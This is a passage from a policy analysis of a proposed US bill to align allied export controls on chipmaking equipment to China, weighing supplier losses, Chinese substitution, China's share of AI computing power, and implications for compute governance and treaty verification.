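Dassen told reporters on 14 October that limiting sales of immersion machines "might slow down China, but it's not going to stop" its toolmakers, according to The Vanguard USA. He argued that the bill would make China develop rival machines faster. ASML would lose a lot of money under the bill, so he has an interest in saying this, but the mechanism behind his argument is plausible.

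A new scanner improves only when a fab runs real wafers through it and tells the maker what went wrong. Chinese fabs have avoided doing this with domestic scanners because they could still buy ASML's better machines. AI Futures Project quotes a Chinese semiconductor executive who told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to run a domestic scanner in its fab. A complete ban would give Aishengna the willing customers that SMEE never had. Critics in IO+ also warn that Chinese engineers could take apart and copy the scanners already in China.

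Beijing has been pushing chipmakers toward Chinese equipment without waiting for the bill. According to reports in late December 2025, officials were applying an unwritten rule that at least half the equipment in new fabs must be Chinese, with waivers for advanced production lines that have no domestic alternative. YMTC's third fab in Wuhan is the first leading-edge memory plant to meet the rule, according to the Tom's Hardware article *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold*. YMTC makes flash storage chips, which gain capacity by adding layers instead of shrinking features, so it can rely on Chinese etching and deposition machines, but it still imports its lithography machines.

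How much a ban would speed up China's switch to domestic machines therefore depends on the type of machine. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition machines are already good enough for advanced production, or nearly so, although they may be slower and in short supply. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, sells etching machines for flash chips with more than 300 layers and is testing its etchers on SMIC's 7-nanometre line. If Japan stopped selling such machines, Chinese fabs would probably turn to Naura and its rival AMEC fairly quickly, and Tokyo Electron could lose that business permanently.

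Chinese fabs would have no comparable alternative in lithography. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, agreed that a ban would add "a lot more motivation" but still called the likelihood of major Chinese competition "pretty low", according to Asianet Newsable. In July, analysts similarly said that Chinese machines did not endanger ASML's dominance unless the United States stepped in, Liu reports in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (2026).

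The bill would also hinder the Chinese toolmakers that could replace foreign suppliers, because it covers components and their factories are on its list. If Japan matched the American controls, Aishengna could lose the Japanese parts in its scanners. A ban would therefore give Chinese toolmakers more customers but make their machines harder to build. In lithography, the second effect is likely to be stronger for the next few years, because extra demand would not help Aishengna much if it lacked the parts to finish its machines. By the mid-2030s, the extra customers could matter more.

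### What would have happened without controls

China's drive to build its own machines began before the American controls, though opponents sometimes write as if the controls started it. The official goals in the table are older than both the 2019 block on EUV and the 2022 controls. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* traces Beijing's interest in lithography further back, to a national science plan that named it a strategic technology. China would have tried to build scanners without the controls, and it missed its immersion goal even with the added motive they gave it.

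Controls may still have changed how hard Chinese companies tried to develop their own equipment. Naura filed 779 patents in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020. But patents vary widely in value, Beijing was raising subsidies over the same years, and we can't observe what Chinese companies would have done without controls.

The effect on Chinese chipmakers is somewhat clearer. TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018, and SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022, about four years later. TSMC moved to 5 nanometres in 2020. In April 2026, Fedasiuk and Torres described SMIC as still developing a 5-nanometre process, with costs 40–50% above TSMC's. By then the gap had grown to about six years. SMIC might have fallen behind anyway, since each generation is harder than the last. But every company that makes 5-nanometre chips cheaply and in volume uses EUV scanners, and SMIC has none. In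 testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McGuire (2025) concluded that the controls had slowed China's advanced chipmaking, and attributed much of what advanced Chinese fabs could still do to allied parts and servicing.

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, examines how export controls affected American suppliers to the Chinese companies they targeted. It compares the suppliers' share prices around each announcement with what the wider market would predict, and the suppliers' later results with those of similar firms. Their shares fell by about 2.5% more than expected, a combined loss of some $130 billion. Their profits, bank borrowing and employment also declined. They dropped Chinese customers whom the controls did not cover, and did not find replacements in friendly countries.

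The study covers controls that the United States imposed alone, across many industries. Unlike those controls, matched controls would stop allied rivals from taking the orders American companies lose, but they would not bring the orders back. The finding about untargeted customers suggests that ASML and Tokyo Electron might also give up more Chinese business than the law required.

### What the suppliers would lose

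ASML (2026) forecasts sales of €44–45 billion for the year and expects China to account for 20%. That is about €9 billion if the share applies to all its sales, but press accounts differ on whether it covers only machines.

IO+ reports Dassen's estimate that a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%. That is too much for servicing alone, since IO+ puts ASML's Chinese service revenue at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, only 2–3% of forecast sales. Dassen's revenue figure, about €6.5 billion, looks much more like the loss of both immersion scanners and service while China keeps buying simpler machines. He estimates that operating income would fall by a larger percentage than revenue, so ASML must earn better margins on this business than on the rest.

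Other customers would probably buy many of the machines that ASML could no longer sell to China. The company said in October that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, even though it intends to raise its capacity for immersion and EUV machines by 30% in 2027. It sold 45 immersion scanners in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Those sales could not replace the service income from scanners already in Chinese fabs, however, and the shortage may not last.

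Tokyo Electron depends on China more than ASML does. Sales to companies already on American lists made up roughly 8% of Tokyo Electron's total revenue in 2024, and this revenue is the most exposed to a ban on shipments to listed factories. The allied toolmakers' sales to such companies slipped slightly in early 2025, according to partial figures in the House Select Committee on the CCP's report. Chinese rivals can already make much of what Tokyo Electron sells, so it has more reason than ASML to fear that lost customers would never return.

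Applied Materials, Lam and KLA have already lost much of this trade, so they have the least to lose from matched controls. McGuire told Congress that the gap between American and allied controls was shifting market share away from American firms. Matched controls would stop that shift. But if a Chinese fab replaced a Tokyo Electron etcher with one from Naura, Lam would gain nothing directly. The American companies would also lose sales of any machine type that officials added to the countrywide list.

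The National Association of Manufacturers and the National Foreign Trade Council joined SEMI's appeal to Senate leaders on 16 October 2026. According to amuse on X, the three groups warned that technical definitions written into law go out of date and that rigid restrictions would damage cooperation with allies and encourage Chinese substitutes. SEMI also represents foreign toolmakers, including ASML and Tokyo Electron, so one cannot tell from its signature what Lam or Applied Materials would choose on their own.

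## What this means for governing AI through computing power

Developers train leading AI models on thousands of specialised chips at once, so anyone who controls the supply of chips has some influence over who can build such models. Compute governance means using that influence to affect how AI develops. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips suit this purpose better than data or algorithms, the other technical inputs to AI. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and sellers can withhold, and only a few companies can make the best ones, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm and send it abroad in seconds.

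The MATCH Act would deny computing power to a rival. Governments could also monitor who has large amounts of it, for example by keeping an international registry of AI chips, or they could agree to limit its use and enforce the limits. Sastry and colleagues discuss several ways to do this, such as capping the speed of the links between chips so that nobody can combine too many chips in one system, or requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. They disagree about which of these measures would be desirable.

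Denying exports can make monitoring and enforcement harder. A company that has cut off a customer no longer sees what the customer is doing, and it has nothing left to withhold if the customer breaks an agreement.

### Machines and chips as points of control

ASML could in principle serve all three aims. It can refuse to sell a scanner, it knows where it installed each one, and it could stop servicing a fab's scanners if the fab broke an agreement. Tokyo Electron and the American toolmakers have similar power over other steps in production.

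Counting scanners would give an inspector only limited assurance. Huawei could probably meet its 2026 target for AI chips with eight or nine of the about 343 immersion scanners that China has imported, so an inspector who lost track of 3% of them could not rule out a hidden production line.

Controls on chips act faster than controls on chipmaking machines, because the chips a country already has soon become a small part of the world's total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that new computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months. If a country with 10% of the total stopped getting new chips, its share would fall to about 5% in nine months and below 1% in three years. A ban on scanners would have no immediate effect, because Chinese fabs would keep making chips with scanners they have already installed or stockpiled.

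Controls on chipmaking machines last longer than controls on chips. A smuggler can send servers through a shell company, but an immersion scanner is harder to smuggle because it is enormous and needs specialists to install it. Chinese substitutes for the best scanners are probably many years away. A president can also approve chip sales at will, while the MATCH Act would fix the controls on machines in law. IFP, a Washington think tank, calls restrictions on powerful AI chips the best way to maximise the American advantage in the short term, but attributes Huawei's inability to produce at scale to the controls on equipment.

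### How much computing power China has

Published estimates of China's share of computing power range from about 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things. Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. This measure ignores memory and software, both weak points of Chinese chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts only chips that Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate where chips have ended up. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch figure without explaining what it covers.

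| Estimate | Period | China | United States | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by Tao | 2025 | About 15% | About 70% | Not stated |
| Epoch AI, by owner | End of 2025 | Just over 5% | Over 70% for five large companies | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips in China's share; no smuggled or rented ones |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 14% (range 9–24%) | No figure | Legal imports, smuggled, Chinese-made and rented chips |
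| Epoch AI, by location | 2022 to October 2026 | About 10% | 72% | Chips by the country where they ended up, including those China makes |

None of these figures is precise. ChinaTalk is confident only that its total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is right to within an order of magnitude. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch's data on large AI clusters, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because so little information is public.

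### From fewer machines to safer AI

The bill's sponsors defend it on military and commercial grounds. Someone whose main worry is dangerous AI might support it for a different reason, which depends on four premises:

1. Matched controls reduce China's supply of advanced chips.
2. A smaller supply leaves Chinese developers with less computing power for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day.
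3. That gives other countries more time, or a stronger position in talks with China.
4. They use the time or the stronger position to make AI safer.

The main objection to the claim about supply is that China gets most of its computing power from sources other than Chinese companies' own chips. ChinaTalk estimates that those chips provide 904,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of the total. Rented chips provide 1.03 million, legal imports 460,000 and smuggled chips 452,000. Without its own chips, China would still have had about a tenth of the world's computing power. Even Huawei's chips often relied on foreign dies and memory.

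These other sources may be shrinking. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule, in effect since 19 November, that requires a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. In its report on Huawei, Epoch AI assumes that the company will use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026, so Chinese fabs will matter more from then on. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only 880,000 H100-equivalents this year, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. Matched controls would probably reduce China's supply, which existing controls have already made small.

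More efficient training weakens the link between chips and frontier AI. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched much more expensive American ones on many tests. DeepSeek reported training it on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 American export rules. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months.

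But efficiency gains also help the leader. A Chinese developer with few chips can eventually reach any given level of capability, but by then the American developers who reached it first will have moved on. Efficiency gains are therefore a serious problem for a policy meant to keep China permanently below some dangerous level of capability, and a smaller problem for one meant to preserve a lead. Sastry and colleagues add that some narrow models could be dangerous without needing much computing power.

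China could also concentrate its computing power on a frontier project. Epoch AI finds that leading developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power, so a government willing to take chips away from other users could support such a project even if its country had only a small share of the world total. There is no sign of this concentration at the Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which according to Epoch AI has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

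Suppose, as a rough calculation, that a model's ability depends only on computing power and training efficiency, and that both countries use the same methods. If computing power doubles every nine months and efficiency every eight, together they double what developers can do about every four months. The United States has about seven times China's computing power by Epoch's count, so China would be about a year behind. Halving China's computing power would add about four months, and removing all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's estimate would not have halved it. The real gap also depends on talent, data and how each country divides its chips, but the calculation suggests that even a large cut would delay China by months rather than years.

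Bargaining strength is harder to measure. A Fudan University commentary, citing a Reuters report, says that AI talks between the United States and China are now coordinated mainly by trade negotiators. It predicts that the talks will move towards export controls. In such talks, an American negotiator bound by the MATCH Act could offer access to chips but not to scanners.

The controls could also lose Washington the trust it needs for an agreement, if Beijing concludes that talk of shared risks is a cover for keeping China behind. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in AI talks to fear of losing the race, and expected tighter controls to follow. The evidence so far is mixed. The new rule on overseas data centres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week, but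 the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Talks can evidently continue after new controls, although neither government has yet had to trust the other with anything important.

The claim that countries would use the time for safety has the least support. A lead does not improve safety if the leading country uses it to build more powerful models sooner. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,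 Bessent says* (2026). By that reasoning, the United States would never be far enough ahead to slow down.

Supporters could answer that a developer with a rival close behind has even less room for caution. That is plausible, but something would still have to make developers use the extra months for testing or restraint, and the MATCH Act does not. A separate proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal minimum safeguards for powerful models. Kasanmascheff reports that one of its sponsors published a revised outline on 19 November, so the proposal is at a much earlier stage than the chip bills.

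### What an inspector could still see

If countries ever agreed to limit AI training, each would want to check that the others complied. Yonadav Shavit proposed a detailed scheme for this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training. Developers would keep records that let inspectors confirm how they had trained the model. Inspectors would also follow the chip supply chain, so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

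Allied alignment could make that last part easier. If the United States, the Netherlands and Japan used the same lists of machines and factories and pooled their sales and service records, they would know which fabs could make advanced chips and could estimate how many. The MATCH Act would bring the lists closer together but would not pool the records. An inspection system would also have to outlast a five-year law, and a government that changed its rules under threat could meet the bill's test and still decline to join the system. Resentment over such threats does not always last, though, as the aftermath of the 1982 pipeline dispute suggests.

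The larger problem is how little anyone can see inside China. Smugglers try to avoid leaving the records that sellers have of legal sales. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, was about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. An inspector with only public evidence therefore could not rule out a hidden stock large enough for a leading laboratory. Smuggling still leaves some traces. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports.

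A separate Chinese supply chain would further reduce what foreign companies know about Chinese chipmaking. If a Chinese fab printed a chip on a Chinese scanner and added Chinese memory, no foreign company would have a record of it. A complete servicing ban would also take ASML's engineers out of the fabs, where they can see which machines are running.

Opponents of the bill cite satellite export controls as a warning. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, recalls that the defence act of 1998 put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts, which they could sell without American permission. Congress did not let the president loosen those rules until the defence act for 2013. Replacing American suppliers would take longer in chipmaking,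 because a chip factory can't find alternatives nearly as easily as a satellite maker could.

Inspectors can do their work without a shared supply chain if the other side lets them in. The United States and the Soviet Union built their missiles separately, yet their 1987 treaty let each inspect the other's bases. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Losing the toolmakers' records would make inspection harder, but much less so than losing China's consent.

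The US-China dialogue has not reached that subject. The two governments agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they set up a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times reports that Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

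None of these commitments limits computing power or lets either country inspect the other's chips. Counting chips could not verify the pledge on military decisions, because that pledge concerns how officers use the software. The dialogue might still lead to inspections if the two governments first agreed on which models were dangerous and how to test them.

### Selling chips while barring machines

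Bart Groothuis, a Dutch lawmaker quoted by Freedom Bunker, complains that Washington wants to stop European sales of chipmaking machines to China while letting American companies sell AI chips there. Nvidia's H200, which Trump cleared for sale in December 2025, is the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export to China, according to McGuire in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*. It is about twice as fast as Huawei's best chip at the arithmetic AI models use. If the aim is to deny China computing power, it makes little sense to sell it the H200 while barring machines that would later be used to make weaker chips.

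Few H200s seem to have reached China under this policy. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" in November, according to AsiaOne, and Nvidia has said it stopped selling the licensed chips. But the company still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, Eastland reports.

There is a reasonable case for controlling chipmaking machines more strictly than chips. Washington can later stop chip shipments, but a scanner already in China keeps printing chips. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that one NXT:1980i scanner can support 100,000 Ascend 910C chips a year. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, that could add about 380,000 H100-equivalents over five years, not far below everything China has legally bought from foreign chip companies. The estimate assumes that the fab has enough memory and other equipment, which Chinese fabs currently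 lack.

Some supporters of chip sales also argue that American chips take customers away from Huawei. IFP doubts this, because Beijing can create demand for Huawei by restricting American imports. Townhall reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, and blames American controls for the growth. Chinese buyers' lack of interest in the H200 fits IFP's explanation better than Townhall's.

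The combination of policies makes sense if the aim is to keep China buying chips instead of making them. But that aim would strengthen the Dutch complaint, because ASML would lose sales so that Nvidia could keep a market.

The two bills proposed alongside the MATCH Act would reduce the inconsistency. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced, would require Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports, and Congress could block a licence by joint resolution, which the president could veto. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January, according to Kasanmascheff. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reports that the Senate version shortened its ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months. The White House added provisions on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres, according to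 *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). The Chip Security Act would give Commerce up to a year to require that exported AI chips have a way to detect diversion, such as location checks or periodic audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that a company could move smuggled chips before an audit it knew was coming.

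Neither bill would settle Groothuis's complaint. Washington could still license the H200, which is a generation older than the chips the AI Overwatch Act would ban. If both bills became law on 20 December 2026, the chip ban could end in June 2028, while the House texts of the MATCH Act would keep the machine controls in force until December 2031.
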